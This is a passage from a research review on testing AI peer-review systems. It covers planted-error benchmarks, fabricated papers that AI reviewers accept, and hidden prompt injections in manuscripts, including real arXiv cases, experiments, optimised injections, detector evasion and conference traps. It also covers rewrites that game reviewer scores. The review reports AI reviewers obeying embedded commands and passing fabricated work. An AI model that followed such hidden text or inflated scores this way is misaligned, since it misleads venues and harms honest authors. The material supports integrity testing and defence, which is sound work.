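| LLM-Review, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.4% | 16.4% |
| AgentReview | 14.8% | 6.0% |
| LLM-Review, with GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 6.4% |
| AI Reviewer | 11.2% | 6.5% |

Multi-Layered Review is Teo and colleagues' system, which takes notes on a paper in two passes before writing the review. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4, and the LLM-Review rows show that part of its lead comes from the choice of model. The AI Reviewer is a version of Lu and colleagues' Automated Reviewer, run on the same o4-mini model. A reviewer can apparently do well on past decisions and still miss most serious errors. The Automated Reviewer matched a human committee's balanced accuracy on conference decisions, but in this test the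 AI Reviewer found only about one in nine contradictions of a paper's main claims.

The low rates for minor contradictions are harder to interpret because some of these errors may be impossible to find. In one example, the altered passage gives different numerical settings for an experiment, which a reader could notice only if the original values appear elsewhere in the paper.

Newer models do much better on other sets. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Their own system, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61.3% and 81.1%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, by Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), covered eight fields from econometrics to genomics. Its best configuration,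 the open-source program OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71. The studies planted different errors and counted detections differently, so their figures may be similar partly by luck. Still, the best systems of mid-2026 seem to have found roughly 60% to 80% of planted errors.

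The number of errors a model finds can depend heavily on the prompt. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A 978-line prompt full of checking instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7 to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3%, but barely changed GPT-5.5. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, improved even more, from 28.8% to 61.0%. With the short prompt it only read the PDF and replied, but with the long one it also wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers. A test result therefore applies to one exact configuration, and knowing only the product or model is little help in predicting what it will catch.

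OpenReviewer, the small model trained on expert reviews, found 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field it was trained on. Its training to imitate reviewers may partly explain these low rates. But another small model, built into a tool for finding errors, did only slightly better (2.3% and 2.8%), so small size is probably also a cause.

Even the best systems missed more than half of some types of error. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the misrepresented citations, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers, while Claude Code could have but never did. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the best configuration found more than 80% of false claims and flawed experiments but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers.

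Automated systems also have trouble noticing missing information. The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the set harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (registering the analysis plan before the study) and about reporting all measures and exclusions. No system flagged their absence. This matters for gaming because an author can easily leave out an unfavourable result without writing anything false.

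Some models find errors that others miss. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found 93 errors, while the best one alone found 71. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors in that test.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

These rates indicate how well the systems would do on real papers only if the planted errors resemble the mistakes researchers make. Language models wrote most of the errors in the 2026 sets. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may tend to be ones that language models can easily detect, which would make the systems look better than they are. They checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous. Most of the errors are therefore real mistakes, but they may not be typical of the ones researchers make.

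An altered passage may also stand out from its surroundings. Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of their contradictions, and the raters found that 34% did not flow naturally from the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously machine-written. Teo and colleagues argue that awkward wording should make the errors easier to find, so low detection rates, if anything, overstate the systems' ability. I find this convincing for the systems that did badly.

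Awkward wording could explain part of Multi-Layered Review's 73% detection rate, because a system may flag a clumsy sentence without having followed the argument. But awkward wording cannot explain why the AI Reviewer missed 89% of the contradictions of main claims.

Litvak points out that the 100 errors are spread evenly across the categories of a checklist, but nobody knows how common each category is in published psychology. If the most common serious faults are omissions, GPT-5.5's score of 71 out of 100 overstates the share of serious faults it would catch in published papers.

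Teo and colleagues also tested their systems on real errors, using 211 papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv with a comment explaining the fault. Multi-Layered Review named the same problem in 16% of cases and a similar one in 26%. The AI Reviewer matched 9% of the withdrawal comments exactly and 14% loosely, against 6.5% of the planted contradictions, so the figures don't quite support Teo and colleagues' conclusion that every system does worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. The comparison is also rough, because most of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics or physics, many are longer than a conference paper, and some comments are vague. One comment mentions only a flaw in "Lemma 9", and the judge did not count a review that doubted the same lemma as an exact match.

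The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) lists another collection, SPOT, with 83 papers and 91 errors that their authors acknowledged. Collections like these avoid artificial wording, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed. A tester can use planted errors for the main measurement and check the result on a smaller set of real ones.

### False alarms

An assessor that criticises everything will name many planted errors. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors, and Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms either, since only experts could separate them from faults that were already in the papers.

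Zubeldia and colleagues examined reviews of the unaltered copies. They count only one earlier benchmark that had fully done so, Dycke and Gurevych's 2025 paper *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. For every system except the two small models, less than 9% of the criticisms of the astrophysics papers were clearly false. On the machine-learning papers, the rate was below 10% for six of the nine larger systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three.

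These percentages are shares of criticisms, and the share of sound papers that an assessor wrongly criticizes can be much higher. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 made 69 criticisms of the 15 machine-learning papers, of which nine (13%) were false. If each false criticism was of a different paper, nine of the 15 papers (60%) received one. Skepthical's rate of 4.0% on the same papers corresponds to about four false criticisms, which could affect up to 27% of the papers. Anyone who quotes a false positive rate for an error-finding tool should therefore specify whether it is a share of criticisms or of papers.

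Criticisms of a paper's mathematics were the least reliable. Across the larger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Software judged whether criticisms were false. For mathematics, that software was Skepthical's own checking module, which may favour Skepthical in the comparison. People checked only the detections in a single paper.

Users of tools like these run into false alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, visitors voted down 283 of its comments. A language model sorted these by likely reason and classed 109 as false alarms. Only 2.5% of all comments got any vote, so these counts don't give an overall error rate.

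The damage from false alarms depends on how many papers are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions contain a serious error and an assessor finds 70 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 900 sound papers, it raises 90 false alarms, and 44% of the flagged papers are actually wrong. If it flags 35% of the sound papers, it raises 315 false alarms, and the share falls to 18%. Combining several systems to find more errors also increases false alarms. Six systems that each independently flag 10% of sound papers would together flag 47% of them.

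The same problem affects attempts to count mistakes in the literature. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how many errors published AI papers contain. False alarms raise the count and missed errors lower it, so the total is only as reliable as the checks on individual findings, and those checks need human experts.

### Fabricated papers that reviewers pass

The 2026 benchmarks mainly count detections, and OpenAIReview doesn't give a score. The best-known evidence on whether reviewers act on their suspicions comes from *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which tested reviewers on fabricated papers. GPT-5 wrote the papers to look sound, inventing results for experiments nobody had done. It used five kinds of misleading presentation, separately and together: exaggerating the improvement over earlier methods, choosing comparisons that favoured the new method,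 making the results look statistically precise, polishing the text for consistency, and including a proof with a hidden gap.

Three OpenAI models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and Jiang and colleagues averaged their overall scores. To set realistic cut-offs, they first ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A cut-off of 7 gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's 31.73%. Papers that scored at least 6.67, a looser cut-off, had an estimated 50% or higher chance of being accepted by the human reviewers.

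| Misleading presentation | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Show of statistical precision | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished consistency | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
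| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the stricter cut-off, the fabricated papers passed about as often as real submissions or more often, and those with exaggerated improvements passed twice as often. GPT-5's writing style may explain part of this, but the experiment had no honest papers by GPT-5 to compare them with. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript also cannot disprove invented results that are consistent with one another, and exaggerated improvements would be a good reason to accept a paper if they were real. The papers with faulty proofs are a fairer test of a reviewer's reading because the errors are in the text, and 35% of them passed.

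The headline figure differs between the published versions. The preprint gives a maximum acceptance rate of 82.0% in both its abstract and its results. The abstract of the ACL 2026 version, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), gives "up to 18%", and the NeurIPS 2025 listing of *BadScientist* has a gap where the number should be. The choice of cut-off can't explain the difference, because the maximum is 67.0% even at the stricter cut-off and no acceptance rate in the preprint's main results is below 32%. Since 18 is 100 minus 82, the ACL abstract may give the share of papers rejected, but that is a guess. The 82% figure matches the detailed results, but it applies only to the most successful strategy at the looser cut-off.

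Jiang and colleagues also found that reviewers often raised an integrity concern and still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance, which they call "concern-acceptance conflict". This happened in 26% to 52% of the papers that o3 flagged, depending on the strategy. The rates for the other two models range from 0% to 100%, but those models flagged too few papers for the rates to be meaningful.

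Raising a concern may still have affected o3's scores. It gave an acceptance-level score to 33% of the papers with exaggerated improvements that it flagged, while the three reviewers together accepted 67% of all such papers at the stricter cut-off. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from one reviewer and the second from the average of three. For papers with a show of statistical precision, the corresponding figures were 52% and 53.5%, so there is no sign that raising a concern made a difference for those papers.

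Asking reviewers to watch for fabrication did not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues told them to judge, in each review, whether the paper was at risk of being fabricated, and tested this on 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. The reviewers raised a concern about 86% of the papers, up from 57%, but they also accepted more papers at the stricter cut-off, 44% instead of 28%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers.

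The models' accuracy at detecting fabricated papers was mostly close to chance. When o3 judged fabrication alongside its review, it flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 67%. When it only looked for fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. The other two models were between 45% and 56% accurate. With 100 papers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so only o3's 67% is clearly better than chance.

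Jiang and colleagues recommend that a conference accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would ensure that the assessor's concerns affect the decision. At o3's error rate, though, senior reviewers would have to check almost half of all genuine papers, and the 18% of fabricated papers that o3 missed would not get this check.

A system that is good at finding errors can still be vulnerable to other kinds of manipulation. Teo and colleagues took 50 rejected papers and added text, invisible to human readers, that asked for a favourable review. The AI Reviewer's average score rose from 6.68 to 8.00, and every system's reviews changed markedly. Multi-Layered Review's average rose by only 0.26 points, but the changes varied widely from paper to paper. It detected the hidden text in eight of the 50 papers, and in most of those it treated the text as a serious ethical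 violation.

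## Testing with hidden instructions in the manuscript

Invisible text can change a review because a language model receives its instructions and the paper as a single stream of text. The model can't reliably distinguish instructions from the material it is supposed to judge, so it may follow a sentence in the paper that is worded as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the command arrives in a document instead of coming from the user. A hidden instruction is a command of this kind that people don't see on the page but software extracts from the file.

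Whether the hidden instruction reaches the model depends on how the PDF is converted. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, checked several converters and found that those that read the text stored in the PDF passed on the invisible words, while one that read an image of the page did not. A test that pastes the instruction directly into the model's input can therefore show a weakness that the complete system doesn't have. A test can also make a system look resistant when the model never received the instruction. One of the systems that Teo and colleagues tested cuts long papers short, which could have removed the instruction, so they added it directly to that system's input.

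### The preprints of 2025

The idea of hiding instructions to AI reviewers in a manuscript circulated before anyone reported authors doing it. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to a social media post of November 2024 and a paper by Rui Ye and colleagues a month later, both meant to expose this weakness in AI review. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden such instructions in papers on arXiv. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for more and counted 18 such preprints. In ten, authors asked only for a positive review; in three, only for a recommendation to accept; and in two, for both. In the other three, they specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

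Lin calls 18 a lower bound, because authors can hide an instruction in the version they submit and delete it before making the paper public. Lin's searches found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) has since reported that a publisher retracted a paper in a biomechanics journal over a hidden instruction.

One author planned to withdraw a preprint. Others defended hidden instructions as protection against lazy reviewers, arguing that if a venue bans AI reviewing, the instructions affect only people who break the ban. Lin replies that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by ordering a review of some other paper. The instructions in the 18 preprints all favoured the authors. They would also make poor traps because language models often praise papers anyway, so a favourable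 review is little evidence that the reviewer used a model.

An author interviewed in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) conceded that a hidden request that didn't benefit the author would have been safer, but pointed out that a reviewer who notices an odd reply can easily work around the trap. That is a reason to make the signal subtle, but it doesn't justify asking for praise. Lin classes the conduct as a questionable research practice, a less serious category than fabrication and plagiarism, and suspects that many authors copied the text from one another, since the wordings are nearly identical.

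### Why the experiments disagree

Keuper had ten models review 1,000 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2024. He tested each model with no added instruction, with a short instruction to review favourably, and with an instruction to review unfavourably. The table shows the share of ratings at "borderline accept" or above for five of the models. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

| Model | No instruction | Favourable | Unfavourable |
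| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Without any manipulation, only two of the ten models in Keuper's test accepted more than 95% of papers, and two more reached 94%, although the abstract reports acceptance above 95% "in many models". A favourable instruction can hardly raise acceptance for these lenient models because they already accept almost every paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose by only six percentage points with the favourable instruction but fell to zero with the unfavourable one, so the model evidently followed both.

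Llama 3.1 and two other models barely reacted to the hidden instruction, but more than half of their ratings were numbers that do not exist on ICLR's scale, so they were not following the legitimate instructions either. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. Keuper also attached the hidden instruction to the converted paper in the user's message, where a model could have taken it for the reviewer's own opinion. It may have been more effective there than it would be inside a PDF.

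In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) got a much weaker result from one of the instructions found on arXiv. They had GPT-4o review two rejected ICLR papers, each five times with the instruction and five times without. One paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the other's stayed at 8.0. The reviews still listed weaknesses, although the instruction forbade it. With only two papers, the rise of 0.4 could easily be noise, and the scores were already so high that the instruction had little room to raise them. The team's own stronger instructions generally succeeded on 26 rejected papers, so a system that resists one crude instruction isn't necessarily safe from stronger ones.

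Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, put hidden instructions into the PDFs of 100 submissions to ICLR 2025. They tried four fixed instructions taken from real preprints. They also had a model rewrite an instruction in up to three rounds, using the assessor's previous review as feedback. Scores run from 1 to 10.

| Assessor | No instruction | Most effective fixed instruction | Optimised instruction |
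| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

The effect of a hidden instruction depends heavily on the combination of wording and model. The fixed instruction that raised DeepSeek's average by 2.80 points raised GPT-5's by only 0.20, while a different one raised GPT-5's by 1.24. A tester who tries only one wording can therefore miss the weakness. Instructions optimised against GPT-5 also raised DeepSeek's scores by 2.72 points, so authors don't need to know which model will read their paper.

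The optimised column somewhat overstates the effect of optimisation. Zhou and colleagues recorded the highest score across all rounds, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed a single score even if the instruction hasn't improved. This could explain part of GPT-5's rise, but could hardly explain averages close to 10.

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tried 15 kinds of manipulation and found a wide gap in resistance between open models, which anyone can download, and commercial ones. The most effective manipulation raised the acceptance rate by 86 percentage points for Mistral Small and 82 for Gemma 3. Among the commercial models, the rate rose by at most 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it didn't rise for GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. Size didn't explain the differences, since Qwen3 is slightly larger than Gemma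 3 but was far more resistant.

However, the commercial models had an easier test. They reviewed only 50 documents, 15 of which were blank conference templates, while the open models reviewed 200. A template's score probably has to rise much more than a borderline paper's to reach "accept". Acceptance rates also miss smaller effects: one manipulation raised GPT-5 mini's average score by 1.84 points on a 35-point scale without getting any more papers accepted. Sahoo and colleagues also counted a refusal or an unreadable reply as a failed manipulation, so an assessor that stopped producing usable reviews would have looked robust.

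GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 100% in Keuper's experiment but didn't change in the one by Sahoo and colleagues. The two studies used different instructions and delivered them differently. Keuper also asked for one overall rating, whereas Sahoo and colleagues added up scores on seven criteria, so a manipulation had to raise several of them to change the decision. The published results can't show which difference mattered most.

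All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports a result for newer ones. Shortly before the ICML 2026 submission deadline, the conference's organisers tried a hidden instruction on leading models, and most followed it more than 80% of the time. The instruction asked only for certain phrases in the review, which a model has less reason to refuse than an order to inflate a score. The result shows that hidden text could still steer current models in early 2026, but not how much it could raise their scores. Later models may not share GPT-5's relative resistance, so each new version needs its own test.

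### Running the test

The tester should score two copies of each paper, one clean and one with a hidden instruction, as in the tests with planted errors, and report both averages. If the tester reports only that 99% of manipulated papers passed, readers can't tell whether the assessor followed the instruction or passes every paper.

The most useful single figure is the share of initially rejected papers that the model accepts once the hidden instruction is added. In Keuper's data, the instruction raised the acceptance rate by 46 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both models accepted practically every paper they had previously rejected.

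Two more copies of the manuscript make the results easier to interpret. One contains a hidden instruction to review the paper unfavourably, which can show whether an assessor follows hidden instructions even if its score for the clean copy is already near the top of the scale. The other contains hidden text irrelevant to the review, which would show whether the assessor is following the instruction or just reacting to the added text. Sahoo and colleagues found that one small model, Tulu 3, raised its scores by about 7.2 points out of 35 under many quite different manipulations, and they suspect that it was giving a default answer.

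The choice of papers also affects the scores they get without hidden instructions. Teo and colleagues used papers that ICLR had rejected, yet the unaltered papers scored above the borderline for acceptance. They suggest that the authors had improved the papers after review and before posting them on arXiv, which is another reason to use the files that the reviewers saw.

Reports of attack success rates should state what counts as success. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of one fixed instruction, DeepSeek raised the scores of 96% of papers by at least two points and 42% by at least three, and either number could be reported as the attack's success rate.

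### Defences and what they cost

Lin recommends that submission systems compare the text extracted from a file with the text recognised in an image of its pages. Words that appear only in the extracted text are suspect. But character recognition makes mistakes with equations, tables and small print, so papers without hidden text will also produce mismatches, and someone has to check them. It takes less work to give the assessor only the text recognised in the page images. This removes invisible text without human review, but leaves the assessor with any recognition errors. Keuper expects somewhat more elaborate instructions to get past this step.

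Another defence is to have a model look for instructions in the text. When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek to do this before scoring, it detected 99 of 100 simple instructions, and the papers' average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 they averaged without the instructions. However, 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points too high, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points too low, perhaps because the model lowered their scores for containing an instruction. A separate detector that deleted the instruction before the assessor scored the paper worked better. Its best version caught 97% of the instructions and left three papers with inflated scores and none with deflated scores.

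The combined version caught only 24% of instructions written to escape detection, and 30 papers scored more than 1.5 points above their clean scores. Zhou and colleagues don't report this test for the separate detector. Their figures come only from manipulated papers, so they don't show how often a detector would delete legitimate text, such as the instructions that research on prompt injection often quotes in full. *SafeReview* (2026) proposes a defence designed for review systems.

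Venues can also punish authors for hiding instructions. ICLR's 2026 policy classes this as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a benchmark that tests, among other things, how well models resist such instructions. Penalties are easy to announce and may deter authors who unthinkingly copy a trick. They work only if the venue can find the text and be sure that it came from the authors and not from conference organisers, who have started hiding instructions too.

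### Hidden instructions that catch reviewers

The ICML 2026 organisers hid an instruction in every submission to find reviewers who pasted papers into chatbots. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and instructed any language model reading it to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer would almost never use both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. People also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

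The organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. They flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. ICML requires authors who submit papers to supply a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing to meet that requirement. The organisers rejected these reviewers' 497 submissions, about 2% of all papers, which presumably also penalised co-authors who had broken no rule.

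The method catches only careless reviewers. A reviewer can remove the instruction or edit the output, and the trap was publicly known for almost the whole reviewing period. The true number of violations is therefore probably higher than 795.

NeurIPS 2026 used a similar trap to enforce its ban on uploading submissions to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, initially flagged and rejected the first paper he reviewed because he thought its authors had hidden the text. He withdrew the flag after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the authors, but Auer fears that others rejected papers without asking.

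The NeurIPS trap may also be less precise than ICML's. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. An honest reviewer might well write the telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes, such as "The claims of the paper". The organisers declined to give details because doing so would make the trap easier to avoid, so outsiders can't calculate its error rate.

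Auer mainly objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Atito thinks it puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review. The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* attacks ICML's version as a sting operation in support of a policy based on a survey that 74 people answered. It predicts that next year reviewers will check for hidden text before they use a chatbot.

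Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, defends the method as "viable and feasible". He says researchers supported it overwhelmingly because they were tired of colleagues who paste in AI-generated reviews. His case is strongest for ICML, where the reviewers had explicitly accepted the ban and the organisers published their error rate. It is weaker for a trap whose accuracy outsiders can't check and which has already led one reviewer to reject a paper, at least briefly, for something its authors didn't do.

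## Testing with rewritten papers whose science is unchanged

Software can strip hidden text out of a manuscript, and a venue can punish the authors who put it there, but neither measure helps against visible edits to an abstract or introduction. Conferences allow authors to polish their papers, and most do. A content-preserving rewrite changes a paper's wording or framing but not its methods, data or results. The tester scores both versions with the same assessor and checks whether the score rises. In the notation S = M + P + ε, M stays fixed, so a consistent rise has to come from P.

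### Keeping the science fixed

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, give a formal version of this condition. Let f(x) be the score that an AI reviewer gives a manuscript x, and let V(x) be the score that careful human experts would agree on. A rewritten version x′ is admissible if

|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ t

where t is a tolerance that allows for the noise in human reviewing. The new text must also pass for normal scientific writing, which Li and colleagues express as a limit on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The assessor fails if an author can find an admissible x′ for which f(x′) is much larger than f(x). The AI score then moves while expert judgement doesn't.

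The test depends on V, yet none of the four main studies of such rewrites had experts score both versions. Instead, they restrict what the rewriter may edit and assume that expert opinion would stay the same. Human reviewers also disagree so much about a single paper that the tolerance t has to be large, and a real improvement of half a point could go undetected. The condition is more useful when applied to averages over many papers, where the experts' mean score should stay the same while the assessor's rises.

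*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed rules for rewriting, which divide each paper into three zones. The rewriter could freely change the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as it added no unsupported scientific claims. It could rephrase and reorganise the method description and the analysis of results, but had to keep the facts. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

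Yang and colleagues also checked whether the rules had worked. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and rated five aspects of the science from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same). A pair passed if it got at least 80% of the possible points, and 20 of the 30 did. Experimental setup averaged 1.93 and method 1.87, but conclusions and main claims averaged 0.97. Yang and colleagues consider this consistent with unchanged science. The evidence does seem to have stayed mostly fixed, but the claims based on it often changed. Even so, an assessor should not raise a paper's score for drawing stronger conclusions from the same evidence, because that makes the paper less sound.

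### Four studies with different rules

In the simplest version of the test, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source file of each of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, along with an AI review, and had the model rewrite the whole paper once. They tested 24 conditions, combining four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewer models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

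But their rules were loose. In one prompt, they asked the model to address every weakness the reviewer had named and to add missing content. In another, they told it to attack the reviewer directly, which is closer to a hidden instruction than to a rewrite. Baumann and colleagues also found that some edits added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The average of 0.45 therefore includes some changes that went beyond presentation.

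Li and colleagues allowed changes only to the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. Of their 100 papers, 40 had been rejected from ICLR 2025, 40 had been rejected from Agents4Science (a conference open to papers written by AI), and 20 had been published in *Nature Communications*. They tried three strategies: paraphrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and framing the contribution more strongly. In each of five rounds, a model produced four rewrites, an AI reviewer scored each one six times, and the best rewrite replaced the current version if it scored higher. Optimising one abstract took about five minutes and cost about $1.

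Li and colleagues compared eight reviews of each original paper with eight of its rewritten version. They counted a rewrite as successful if the mean score rose and a statistical test gave a probability below 5% of a rise that large occurring by chance. At least one of the three strategies succeeded for about 38% of the 80 rejected conference papers. The successful papers gained 1.31 points from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT 5.4 Mini.

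Yang and colleagues tested three reviewer models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, on over 500 recent preprints. Their system chose edits to each paper in response to the AI reviews, for up to eight rounds. It kept a new version only if the reviews had become more favourable in both text and score. Averaged over the three reviewers, 75.1% of papers gained at least one point, the study's threshold for success, and the mean gain over all papers was 1.21 points.

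In the largest study, Hatzel and colleagues put 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review through ten rounds of review and editing. One open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed the papers, edited them and checked the edits. They compared three editing rules. The "constrained" rule allowed only cosmetic changes, the "default" rule neither forbade nor encouraged deeper ones, and the "adversarial" rule let the model do anything to get the paper accepted, including inventing results. The 36% in their abstract comes from the constrained rule, under which the scores of another 22% of papers fell.

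| Study | Papers | Text open to editing | Search | Success means | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 | Whole paper | One rewrite | Mean change reported instead | +0.45 |
| Li and colleagues | 80 rejected conference papers | Abstract | 5 rounds of 4 rewrites, best of 3 strategies | Statistically significant rise | About 38%; +1.31 and +0.88 among successes |
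| Yang and colleagues | Over 500 | Framing freely, technical prose with limits | Up to 8 rounds | Rise of at least 1 point | 75.1%; +1.21 over all papers |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 | Whole paper, cosmetic edits only | 10 rounds | Any rise | 36% rose, 22% fell |

The gains in the last column differ more than they appear to, because Li and colleagues average only over successes, whereas Yang and colleagues average over every paper. If the scores of the remaining 62% of Li and colleagues' papers stayed the same on average, the mean gain over all their papers was about 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.33 for GPT 5.4 Mini. These figures are close to Baumann and colleagues' 0.45 and well below Yang and colleagues' 1.21.

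A comparison on shared papers helps to explain the gap. Yang and colleagues ran four methods on one subset of their preprints, with two of the same reviewers:

| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rewrite of the whole paper, after Baumann and colleagues | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract, after Masahiro Kaneko | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper without an adversarial aim | +0.90 | +0.55 |
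| The full method of Yang and colleagues | +1.53 | +1.02 |

Both repetition and access to the whole paper seem to matter. Yang and colleagues ran Kaneko's method with far fewer attempts than he had used, so its row may understate the gain from rewriting the abstract alone. In the third row, perhaps the most important for ordinary use, an agent that kept revising in response to AI feedback got more than half the gain of a system built for the attack. An author who does the same before submitting could get a similar advantage without meaning to deceive anyone.

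### Rises that come from luck

As with the optimised hidden instructions, an author who keeps the best-scoring of many rewrites will see a gain even if rewriting has no effect. Suppose single reviews of the same paper have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is realistic because the eight ratings Li and colleagues use to illustrate a noisy verdict have a standard deviation of 0.64. An average of six reviews then has a standard deviation of 0.6/√6, or 0.245. The highest of 20 such averages is about 1.87 standard deviations above the true mean, so the winning rewrite appears 0.46 points better than the original.

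New reviews of the winning version remove this false gain. That version led because its first reviews happened to be high, and new reviews are equally likely to be high or low, so the expected difference is zero. The false gain would be 0.65 with three reviews per rewrite, which is the number in one of Li and colleagues' captions, though their text says six.

Three of the four studies avoid this error in their main results. Baumann and colleagues made one rewrite and scored it, so there was no winner to choose. Hatzel and colleagues scored the version from the tenth round, even if an earlier one had done better. Li and colleagues selected a winner but took their final scores from eight separately sampled reviews.

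Yang and colleagues don't describe reviewing the winning version again, so chance may have inflated its score. Their reviewers were very consistent, though, with a standard deviation between reviews of the same paper that averaged 0.28 for Sonnet 4, 0.19 for GPT-5-mini and 0.10 for Sonnet 4.5. Picking the highest of eight scores, each the average of three reviews, would by chance add about 0.23 points for Sonnet 4 and less for the other two. The reported gains were 1.47 for Sonnet 4, 0.91 for GPT-5-mini and 1.24 for Sonnet 4.5, so selection can account for only a small part of them.

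Success rates need the same check, because some papers would count as successes even if rewriting did nothing. A single test at the 5% level gives a false success for one paper in 20. Li and colleagues gave each paper three chances to succeed, which would raise the rate to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, if the three tests were independent. The tests probably share eight reviews of the original, which would lower the rate to about 12%.

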